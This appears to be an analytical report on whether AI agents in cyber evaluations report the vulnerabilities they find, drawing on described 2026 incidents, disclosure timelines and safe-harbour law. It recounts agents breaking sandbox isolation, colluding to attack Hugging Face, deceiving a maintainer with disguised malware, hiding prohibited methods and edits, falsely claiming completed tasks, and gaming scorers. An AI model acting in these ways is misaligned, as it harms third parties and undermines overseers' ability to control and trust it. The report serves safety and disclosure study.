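If *B* is 100 and *C* is 5, the certainty that the agent needs depends heavily on its evaluator:

| Chance that the evaluator fails to pass the warning on (*q*) | Chance that the target is real (*p*) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 or lower | No chance is high enough |

If the evaluator fails one time in ten, the agent should therefore send it a note when the probability that the target is real reaches 0.1%, stop at 1%, and write to the owner only if the target is more likely than not to be real. Once an engineer has checked the address, *p* is close to either 0 or 1, and *C* is lower because a person has reviewed the message. The same warning is then much more likely to be worth sending than when only the agent had looked at it.

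Break-ins went unnoticed for weeks or months in 2026, but by Anthropic's accounts none of its agents had sent a note. The delays therefore show how easily evaluators miss an intrusion that no agent has reported, whereas *q* is the chance that they would fail to act on a clear warning. A defender of direct warnings could still fairly argue that *q* is high for evaluators that do not read what their agents write. If *q* were nine in ten, the threshold for writing to the owner would fall to about 6%, and the research model was well past that once it had recognised a real company.

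## Whom have agents told so far, and what changes their behaviour?

The models in Anthropic's incidents seem to have told nobody about the real systems they entered. Agents in other 2026 tests communicated a great deal, but mostly with other agents. They wrote to a particular person only when someone had instructed them to or when they were trying to deceive that person. None of the main incident reports describes an agent warning its evaluator or a maintainer about a flaw on its own initiative.

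### OpenAI's agents shared their findings with one another

The most detailed evidence concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what those agents wrote to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. During six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' improvised message board. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

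OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The first message came from an agent working on an ExploitGym task. The agent had concluded that the bug it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It noticed that other agents were using the same package service, so it left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents had done something similar in training. OpenAI found a note from 12 May in which an agent that could not reach a protein database file asked any other agent that found the file to upload a copy.

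On the morning of 10 July, one agent found exposed Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and immediately posted them to the board. About 19 hours later, it found a flaw that let it read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its reproduction, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to use it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack.

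As in good disclosure practice, the finder reported promptly and a second party confirmed the flaw. But the report went to recipients that could not fix the flaw and aimed to exploit it. If the agent had sent OpenAI a note when it found the credentials, and someone had read it, OpenAI would have had most of a day to stop the runs. OpenAI may no longer need such a note, since it estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

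The agents also developed rules for working together, which let an agent claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 posted cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing, and went ahead. Still, agents that could organise themselves this much could presumably write a clear note to an engineer.

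### How often the agents considered telling a person

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting, or tried to alert, people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity by other agents. The search returned ten results, some of them false positives. That left "3-6 actual examples" of an agent considering it, or at most about 0.5% of the transcripts. None of those agents alerted anyone.

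The agents' reasoning suggests why. One considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face and wrote, "We can notify? No user," but did not look for another way to reach someone. A third saw a private key in logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the other agents. An agent that refused to join the attack, which it considered malicious, also told no one about its objection, much like the research model in Anthropic's incident that stopped without telling anyone.

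At least one agent could have emailed a person, because it had found email credentials in an outside system that the agents had broken into. It considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access, and it asked the board for consent to send the email. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact that might amount to social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. Judging by the names on the board, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the flaw.

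These agents had stronger reservations about writing to a stranger than about breaking into a company. This is only one case, and the email would have been a request, not a warning. But training agents to avoid unsolicited contact could plausibly suppress honest warnings along with scams. People who want the evaluator to handle disclosure would welcome that, as long as the agent treats its own evaluator differently from a stranger.

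The general rate of reporting is harder to estimate. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For 1,300 transcripts, that is 0.23%. But these trials were not independent, because the agents were reading one another's messages. The search may also have missed cases, as a similar search for falsified tool outputs did. If it could detect only half of real alerts, the limit would double to 0.46%.

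A bigger problem is that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, but the researchers mainly saw those that had used the board. An agent that never found the board but mentioned a flaw in its final answer would not normally be in the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that searched the transcripts, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

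The search also looked for agents reporting misconduct by other agents, which is a narrower question than whether agents disclose vulnerabilities. Nobody has published how many agents considered telling OpenAI or JFrog about the flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI's staff reported one of those flaws to JFrog themselves.

These agents were willing to spend effort on reports when they knew of other agents that wanted them, so saving effort under a step limit does not explain well why they would leave out a note. Many wrote up discoveries that could not help with their own tasks. Some risked failing their tasks to set up scripts that would send the board information about the scoring program after their runs had ended. Others agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs early.

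An agent that reported a flaw to a person could also have lost the use of it. One agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the file it wanted, "to avoid swarm and service patch", apparently because it worried that wider use would lead somebody to repair the flaw. This was unusual, and the researchers found little reasoning about avoiding detection by people. Most of the agents seem never to have thought of telling OpenAI's staff about their findings, rather than to have hidden them.

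### AISI's agents contacted people to deceive them

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed after its own incident in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The review covered seven models and, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, more than 212,000 messages.

As in OpenAI's incident, some agents wrote to other agents. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with any agent working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it left behind, and later agents found and used them. These agents ran separately, and AISI had given them no tool for communicating. An agent that discovers a flaw and writes about it in public may therefore be informing other copies of itself, even if it addresses no one in particular.

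Unlike OpenAI's agents, one of AISI's contacted a maintainer. It presented malicious code as a fix for a crash, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this to the maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then replaced the malicious part with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. The maintainer refused the code.

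The agent was also dishonest with other AI systems. A summary from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, describes a fake automated message telling the next AI agent that the code had already been approved. An evaluator that lets one agent check another's vulnerability reports would need to guard against this, for example by having the second agent repeat the test instead of trusting the first one's account.

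### An early Mythos Preview told a researcher and then the public

The clearest case of an agent telling a person about an escape came from a test in which it was instructed to do so. Anthropic described the test in the April 2026 system card (a detailed safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The model got past the limits on its internet access and emailed the researcher.

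Without being asked, the model also posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

The email is weak evidence of whether an agent would report an escape unprompted, since sending a message was part of the assignment. It does show that a model can follow an instruction to report even when that takes considerable work. The public posts are better evidence of what the model did on its own initiative. A human researcher who found the same weakness would normally tell Anthropic privately and not publish the details until the company had fixed the sandbox. The model told the right person but also published the details, which might have helped another agent escape.

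Another incident in the same system card suggests that the posts were not completely isolated. An early version of the model was preparing code-related material for an Anthropic employee and put it on a public GitHub page, against the employee's intentions. An evaluator that tells an agent to "report any vulnerability" should therefore name the recipient and tell the agent not to publish anything.

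Early versions also sometimes concealed what they had done. In one case, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. Instead of admitting this, it worked out an answer separately and reasoned that its final submission should not be suspiciously accurate. In another, it found a way to edit files without permission and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, but an agent that behaves this way would hide the kind of sandbox flaw that an evaluator most needs to hear about.

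Anthropic changed the model's training several times with these problems in mind and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. This suggests that training can make a model more open about its own conduct, but it wasn't a controlled comparison because other things also changed between versions.

The system card also describes one case of a model warning a person unprompted. During adversarial testing, an early version received malicious instructions from whoever had configured it, and it disclosed them to the user instead of following them. That user was already in the conversation, but most agents in a capture-the-flag test have no such person and would have to find someone to tell.

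### The causes that investigators found

**Impossible tasks.** Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on the board had never been solved by any model. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability, which is more than OpenAI's own count of unsolved tasks. In AISI's tests, a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving its scope. An agent in this situation could usefully report that the task is broken. OpenAI's agents often told one another this, but an automatic scorer gives no credit for reporting it.

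OpenAI describes two agents that received rewards in training after getting around restrictions. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test environment, used it to get the original, and submitted a copy. The other had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the website did not allow, so it obtained administrator rights and changed the time.

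Each of these agents had found a real flaw in its environment, and training rewarded it for using the flaw. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. It did not measure whether reporting became less common, but agents that are rewarded for exploiting a flaw and not for reporting it will probably learn to exploit it without telling anyone.

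OpenAI also gave some agents very large reasoning budgets to measure the most they could do. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Persistence helps agents find difficult vulnerabilities, so evaluators will be reluctant to train it away.

**Messages from other agents.** OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. In the training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but justified continuing because "task impossible, peers doing it".

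Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
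| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target system | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents were looking for a way to get a passing score, and only a quarter cited an assignment. The board seems to have mattered mainly because it gave agents a method and some hope of success, so stopping agents from giving each other orders would not have been enough.

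According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors in its agents' attacks on real targets, including that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. Willison thought open internet access and disabled safeguards made the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

Missing instructions explain less of what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI told its agents in their prompts that they must use the specified vulnerability and would fail if they used any other route. The agents discussed this restriction at length and tried to disguise their violations. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. The agents understood the limit but were willing to break it, so stating the scope more clearly would probably have done little unless their goals also changed.

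### Experiments on instructions and reporting channels

The largest reported effect comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromised systems outside its scope. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it normally gives research models with its production set-up, which uses different surrounding software and a fuller system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before its task). With the production set-up, the rate could fall more than 100-fold.

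The result is preliminary, and it is unclear which part of the set-up was responsible. OpenAI attributes the figure to its ChatGPT software in one passage and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. The Codex system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, so these instructions may account for much of the effect. If so, evaluators could add similar instructions to a capability test without switching the classifiers back on. They would need to check that the agent still tried as hard on tasks it could solve legitimately.

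However, OpenAI measured whether agents broke into things, not whether they told anyone what they found. An agent that noticed a flaw in the package service, left it alone and never mentioned it would count as a complete success in this evaluation.

OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that require special permission. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tried it on. This shows that a model can recognise such actions when that is its job. An evaluator could get more warnings by assigning one agent to report than by relying on an agent with a different task.

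Timing may matter too. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the scope worked best immediately before the harmful action. Those replays also measured stopping rather than reporting, but an instruction to report flaws might likewise work better when a program crashes unexpectedly than if it appears only at the start of a long run.

There is less evidence on reporting channels. Anthropic came close to testing one when it let its research model end an impossible task if the model gave a valid reason. That reason was a kind of report, but about a broken task rather than a vulnerability.

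*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that could easily reach a responsible person. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had its own email account and an owner it could contact through the chat service Discord. The agents answered routine emails themselves but referred suspicious messages and unusual cases to their owners. They also tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act independently.

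These agents behaved much more like cautious employees than OpenAI's agents did, which gives some support to the view that agents should tell their evaluators. But the study had no comparison group of agents with no owner to contact, the agents were not competing for a score, and both models are now old. Faults in the scheduling software may also have made the agents seem less independent than they were.

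In several cases, an agent also said it had completed a task when it had not, including one in which it claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents could not reliably recognise when a situation was beyond their competence and hand it over to a person. An agent under test needs that ability to interrupt a hacking task and report a flaw it was not looking for.

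In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 emailed journalists and the police, which shows that a model may contact outsiders without being specifically asked to, at least when its prompt encourages bold action. The Hugging Face agents were not encouraged in this way, and the misconduct they would have reported was largely their own. Neither result shows how often an agent would write to a maintainer about an ordinary bug, which involves no wrongdoing and may not seem important to the agent.

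### What the November 2026 models changed

The newest models seem better at staying within their limits. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%, so most of the improvement came before this release. Some of it may also reflect the newer models' greater suspicion that they are being tested. The figures do not show whether Mythos 5.2 told anyone about the weaknesses it declined to use.

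OpenAI has measured something closer to reporting, namely whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models failed to do this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, even though they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an agent that respects its sandbox will also report vulnerabilities in it.

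An agent has more reason to mention a missing file, which affects the task the user requested, than an unrelated vulnerability in somebody else's software. If the new models leave out even the missing file, they may well leave out the vulnerability, although nobody has tested this directly. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which is the best evidence so far that instructions can change what an agent reports as well as what it does.

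An evaluator could run a fairly small experiment to test whether a reporting channel, with or without an instruction to use it, makes agents report more vulnerabilities. Agents would get an ordinary hacking task on software with a second, unrelated flaw that they were likely to trigger. The evaluator would randomly assign them to have no reporting channel, a channel alone, or a channel with an instruction to use it. If 5% of agents used the channel, 200 runs would produce about ten reports. At the 0.23% upper limit from the Hugging Face transcripts, 200 runs without a channel would produce less than one report on average.

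Agents might recognise a planted flaw as a test of their honesty, so evaluators should also look at completed runs. CyberGym's records contain hundreds of crashes that did not match the assigned vulnerability and that nobody had planted to test honesty. Evaluators could check how many of the agents that triggered these crashes mentioned something unexpected in their final answers.

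## Do reports passed on by people reach maintainers in time?

Telling the evaluator is enough only if the evaluator passes the finding on quickly. None of the agents in the main incidents of 2026 seems to have sent its evaluator a note, so nobody has directly measured how quickly evaluators pass such notes on. But evaluators had other clues, such as alerts, an outage and old transcripts, and their published dates show how long they took to notice a problem and then to tell the people affected.

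### Ten days from the first exploit to the report

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory and gained administrator control of OpenAI's copy. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but let the test continue. The agents kept control until their traffic brought the service down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an administrator account that no employee had created. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July.

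JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) credits OpenAI with disclosing its findings "responsibly and immediately". That is fair for this flaw if the delay is measured from 5 July, when responders understood what had happened. The delay was ten days if measured from the first exploit, and nine of those days passed before OpenAI recognised the compromise.

JFrog probably waited longer to hear about an earlier flaw in Artifactory. Agents used that flaw to reach the internet on 26 May, and at about that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent with internet access it should not have had. If JFrog first heard about the flaw on 6 July, that was 41 days after the agents used it.

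On 27 July, 21 days after OpenAI's report, JFrog published an advisory for what appears to be the same flaw. At that pace, if an agent had emailed JFrog on 26 June, the advisory would have come out on 17 July, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A clear note to OpenAI would have been more useful than an email to JFrog, because OpenAI could have stopped the test and JFrog could not.

Repairing that one flaw wasn't enough to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the vulnerable paths and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they went on to exploit several more unknown flaws in Artifactory.

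OpenAI found at least nine flaws in Artifactory, but the full number is uncertain. ToolsLib (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI in a single July release. OpenAI's agents also exploited a ninth flaw, CVE-2026-66384, which JFrog did not publish until 12 August. JFrog published 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August, compared with two in the previous two years. Its list does not credit the finders, and JFrog's own staff may have found many of them once they started looking.

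JFrog could repair its cloud service itself, but customers who run their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version. The company argues that speed of repair is now the most important factor in security and that a vendor who takes weeks to act on a zero-day helps attackers, which is also true of an evaluator who delays reporting one.

### Noticing took much longer than telling

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, after a separate alert, and it told Hugging Face that day.

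Anthropic took longer to notice the three incidents in its July review.

| Event | Began | Evaluator recognised it | Evaluator told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April (earliest) | 23 and 24 July | 27 July |

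The organisation affected in April therefore waited between 88 and 117 days to hear from Anthropic, which knew for only the last three or four of those days. The January intrusion that the July search missed went unrecognised for about six months or more.

In every case in the table, people passed the news on within four days of understanding it. The long delays came before they understood it. A note from the agent could have shortened those delays as much by going to the evaluator as by going to an outsider, provided that somebody read it and acted. The alert of 27 June is a reason to doubt that somebody would have. A note reading "I have administrator control of your package server" would have been harder to dismiss than a report of suspicious scanning, but the same staff would have decided what to do about it.

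OpenAI's new response plan covers who decides on notifying affected parties, but it seems to set no time limit for notifying them. A limit of a day or two would match how quickly OpenAI did so in July.

These were also emergencies, with executives and outside investigators paying attention. A possible bug in an image library is a routine matter, and it would be one of many waiting to be handled.

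### Thousands of findings in the queue

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Most come from deliberate searches rather than capability tests, but the figures show how many reports people can handle. The latest update is from 2 November, 164 days after the figures for 22 May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
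| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Disclosed, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |

If Anthropic stopped reporting and maintainers continued at the same pace, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458.

Both rates are underestimates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the report totals are lower for November than for October because Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to be duplicates of one another, so the company sent more than 21 reports a day. The patch count includes only the repairs Anthropic knows about, and maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports. They will also decide that some of the bugs aren't worth fixing. But even if maintainers had made three times as many patches as Anthropic knows about, they would be fixing fewer than half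 as many flaws as Anthropic was reporting.

Reports are also delayed before they are sent. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. That leaves up to 4,147 confirmed findings unreported, although some are duplicates or already known. Anthropic says that independent human review limits the pace, and that it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

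Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may include false positives. Its policy generally requires human confirmation, but most of its reports went out without the most independent form of it, the outside firms' review.

A capability test adds few findings to these totals, but a flaw found in one may join the same queue behind thousands of others, where no disclosure deadline applies yet. Evaluators could avoid this by giving test findings to a named engineer instead of adding them to the queue.

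### Maintainers now receive mostly real bugs

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, whereas only 6% of CyberGym's unexplained crashes in 2025 still occurred in the current release. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CyberGym's crashes were unfiltered by-products of another task, and Anthropic's 94.2% includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer will not fix. Still, accuracy is clearly much less of a problem than it was. If the unreviewed reports were wrong as often as the reviewed ones, fewer than 200 of the 3,225 would be false.

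Filtering out false reports saves less time when most reports are correct. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to assess a report and another eight to fix a real flaw, and 20 reports arrive. If one is real, the work takes 48 hours, and a perfect filter would save 38 of them. If 19 are real, the work takes 192 hours, and the filter would save two. These hours are invented, but other plausible numbers would give a similar pattern. Once most reports are correct, a maintainer gains more from a candidate patch, a reliable severity rating and the removal of duplicates than from another check on whether the bug exists.

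A large organisation can cope with many real bugs at a time. Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, whereas in 2025 Mozilla had been shipping 20 to 30 security fixes a month (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *MOBILECYBENCH*). Smaller projects are slower. Zhang and colleagues found 23 new vulnerabilities while building and running a test of hacking agents on 13 Android apps, and reported them all. By the time of the paper, maintainers had validated 12 and patched seven. In Anthropic's much larger set, maintainers had responded to 71% of reports.

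Most of the delay in fixing the PHP flaws came after Wiz Research reported them. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison, Wiz Research discovered the first flaw on 19 August and reported its findings five days later, on 24 August, after confirming that they affected two widely used website systems. PHP's security team acknowledged the reports on 21 September, and the fix came out on 21 October, 58 days after the findings were reported.

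Under the earlier model of independent discovery, if others take 30 days on average to find such a flaw, the chance that someone finds it is roughly 15% within five days and 86% within 58 days. Another firm also reported the PHP flaws. Skipping Wiz's five days of checks would have saved little time, and it might have added a longer delay later if PHP's developers had needed to do the checking themselves.

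Zhang and colleagues propose a way to automate part of that work. They write small programs called probes, each of which checks one thing an app must guarantee. The home-automation app Home Assistant, for example, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. One of the agents found a flaw that broke this guarantee. To assess a report, a computer runs the submitted attack against a clean copy of the app and then runs every probe.

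General checks, such as whether the app crashes or leaks planted secrets, caught none of the successful attacks. All 124 successful runs set off probes that the researchers had written for the particular app. A maintainer who wants this kind of filter therefore has to specify what the software is supposed to protect. This takes time, and Zhang and colleagues wrote 495 probes for their 13 apps. But the maintainer would need to write the specification only once, and an evaluator could then run the probes before sending any reports.

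### From fix to attack in days or minutes

Attackers can study a fix before users install it. In Anil Madhavapeddy's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *28th August 2026*, probes for a flaw in the OCaml web library cohttp arrived about ten minutes after the patch appeared. He says that discussing a patch normally takes a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. Automated probes hit most public websites, so the timing could be partly a coincidence.

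His own experiment is harder to dismiss. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes his finding that his agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of what the flaw was about, so he could have been exploiting it well before the public patch. He knew the software well, which presumably helped. But if a rumour is enough to work out an attack, every extra person who hears about a flaw before the fix is a risk, including people at the evaluator. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his conclusion that embargoes protect less than they did, so projects need to patch and release faster.

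Criminals were nearly as quick to exploit Artifactory. The Hacker News' *CISA Adds 5 Actively Exploited Artifactory, ScreenConnect, and RouterOS Flaws to KEV* (2026) describes attackers who combined three Artifactory flaws to take over companies' servers between 15 August and 8 September. JFrog had published one flaw on 27 July and another on 12 August, three days before the attacks began. It published the third, the most severe, on 28 August.

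The dates for the third flaw conflict. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) dates the first attacks on it to a few days after publication. If the attackers used all three flaws from the start, they had this one 13 days before JFrog announced it, but they may have added it later. It is also unclear who discovered the three flaws, so the attacks can't be blamed on OpenAI's tests, although the publicity may have drawn attention to the product.

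Customers who kept Artifactory up to date had some protection. The flaw JFrog published on 27 July affected only versions older than 7.133.11, and JFrog was already issuing releases numbered 7.161 by then. OpenAI had also been slow to update one of its machines. On 19 July, its agents adapted a published attack on a recently disclosed Linux flaw and used it to gain control of that machine.

Some maintainers have concluded that keeping AI-found flaws secret is hardly worth the effort. In the April mailing-list discussion, one participant was tempted to stop handling them under embargo, partly because there were so many. Tarreau (2026), a longtime Linux kernel developer, replied that he was increasingly treating such flaws as already public. An evaluator that shared this view would have little reason to hold a finding for long.

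### Faster warnings or stricter checks?

Attackers act quickly, which is a reason to warn maintainers at once, but maintainers' workload is a reason to send them fewer and better reports. Disclosure deadlines make this conflict worse because they run whether or not the maintainer has time to read the report.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 confirmed flaws in a project that can fix two a week, and publishes each one 30 days after reporting it. If the evaluator reports all 20 today, the project will have fixed eight or nine by the deadline, and the rest will become public without a fix. If it reports two a week, the project can fix each one in time, but the last pair won't go out for nine weeks. If independent discovery takes 30 days on average, there is an 88% chance that somebody else will find a given flaw in that last pair before the maintainer hears about it.

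Neither option is good, but the order of the reports matters a lot. If three of the 20 flaws are dangerous, the evaluator can send those today and pace the others. It can also tell the maintainer how many more are coming, so the maintainer can ask for help or for the whole batch. Anthropic already puts critical and high-severity flaws first.

The PHP dates suggest that the shorter deadlines that take effect in 2027 will be hard to meet. A 30-day deadline counted from 24 August would have fallen on 23 September, two days after the PHP team acknowledged the reports. Even with the 14-day extension that Anthropic's new policy allows, the details would have become public two weeks before the fix. PHP would have met Project Zero's coming 60-day limit with two days to spare. Maintainers may speed up if they know a deadline is firm, and AI can help them write patches, but a project that takes four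 weeks to acknowledge a report would have to get much faster to meet a 30-day deadline.

The checks worth doing before reporting a flaw found during a test, such as trying the agent's input on the current release, take hours. If the flaw still looks real and serious, the evaluator should write to the maintainer that day and say what it has not yet confirmed. Weeks of further analysis would mostly duplicate work the maintainer has to do anyway. A minor flaw can wait for a fuller check, because reporting it early would bring little benefit and could waste the maintainer's time if the report is wrong.

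An agent writing directly to the maintainer would save a few hours compared with this procedure, and months compared with an evaluator that doesn't read its logs. The direct route is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator is bad, but bad evaluators are also the least likely to give the agent a carefully restricted tool for contacting maintainers.

### Does a test agent's exploit count as active exploitation?

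Disclosure policies set shorter timelines when attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a seven-day target in such cases. But these policies were written with criminals and spies in mind, not agents that exploit flaws during evaluations.

The US government may already have treated exploitation by OpenAI's agents as active exploitation. CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which US federal agencies must fix by set dates. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reports that in late August CISA added the Artifactory flaw CVE-2026-66384 and the Linux flaw that the agents had used. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, connects both additions to the agents. CISA's notice, reproduced in Viry.cz's *CVE-2026-66384*, cites "evidence of active exploitation"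 but doesn't name anyone.

CISA may have had other evidence, particularly for the Linux flaw, since an attack on it was already public. If CISA was relying on OpenAI's account, it did not treat the exploitation differently because a test agent was responsible. Agencies had about two weeks, until 10 September, to fix CVE-2026-66384, the same amount of time they got for two of the Artifactory flaws that criminals had used.

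A short deadline for publishing a flaw's details can do harm if no fix exists, whereas a short deadline for installing an existing fix does no harm beyond the extra work. The usual justification for publishing quickly is that attackers already know about the flaw, so secrecy protects them more than it protects users. But if only an agent in a sealed sandbox has exploited the flaw, attackers may not know about it, and early publication would reveal it to them. If OpenAI had applied a seven-day limit to the flaw it reported on 6 July, the details would have come out on 13 July, two weeks before JFrog's advisory.

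That reasoning fails once the agent gets out of the test environment. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials whether the intruder was a criminal or a model looking for test answers. OpenAI's agents had also stored material for the attack using CVE-2026-66384 in an account on another company's public storage service, where strangers might have found it before OpenAI removed it.

A reasonable rule would be to treat a flaw as actively exploited if the agent used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to the test, or if a working attack left the evaluator's control. CVE-2026-66384 probably meets the second condition. The crashes in CyberGym meet neither condition, so the ordinary deadlines should apply to them.

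If the agent built a working attack, the evaluator should tell the maintainer privately, even when the flaw falls outside this rule. The attack proves that the flaw is dangerous in practice, so the maintainer can prioritize the repair without anyone publishing the details early.

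## Who is authorised and legally protected to make the report?

If an agent crashes an image library inside a sandbox, the evaluator can write to the library's maintainers with little legal risk. Hacking laws in the US and Britain forbid accessing computers without permission, and the only computer involved belongs to the evaluator. Telling a maintainer privately about a bug is not a hacking offence in either country. Closed-source software is slightly more complicated, because its licence may forbid reverse-engineering.

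Confidentiality agreements are a more likely obstacle, because a contractor testing an unreleased model may need the developer's consent before telling anyone what the model found. The two companies can agree before the test that the contractor may report flaws in other people's software.

The evaluator's legal position is much worse if the agent found the flaw by entering somebody else's system. Human security researchers have had this problem for decades. Their main protection is safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that shields good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans.

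### How safe harbour works for people

A company that offers safe harbour tells researchers what they may test and promises not to take legal action if they keep to the conditions. Anthropic's rules for people who test its systems, last revised in May 2026, are fairly typical. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if researchers test only to find and report vulnerabilities. They must stay in scope, so they may not trick its staff or attack other people's accounts. They may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They may not download or keep data, and they must say in their report if they saw any by accident. In return, Anthropic acknowledges reports within three business days and promises not to take legal action against the researcher.

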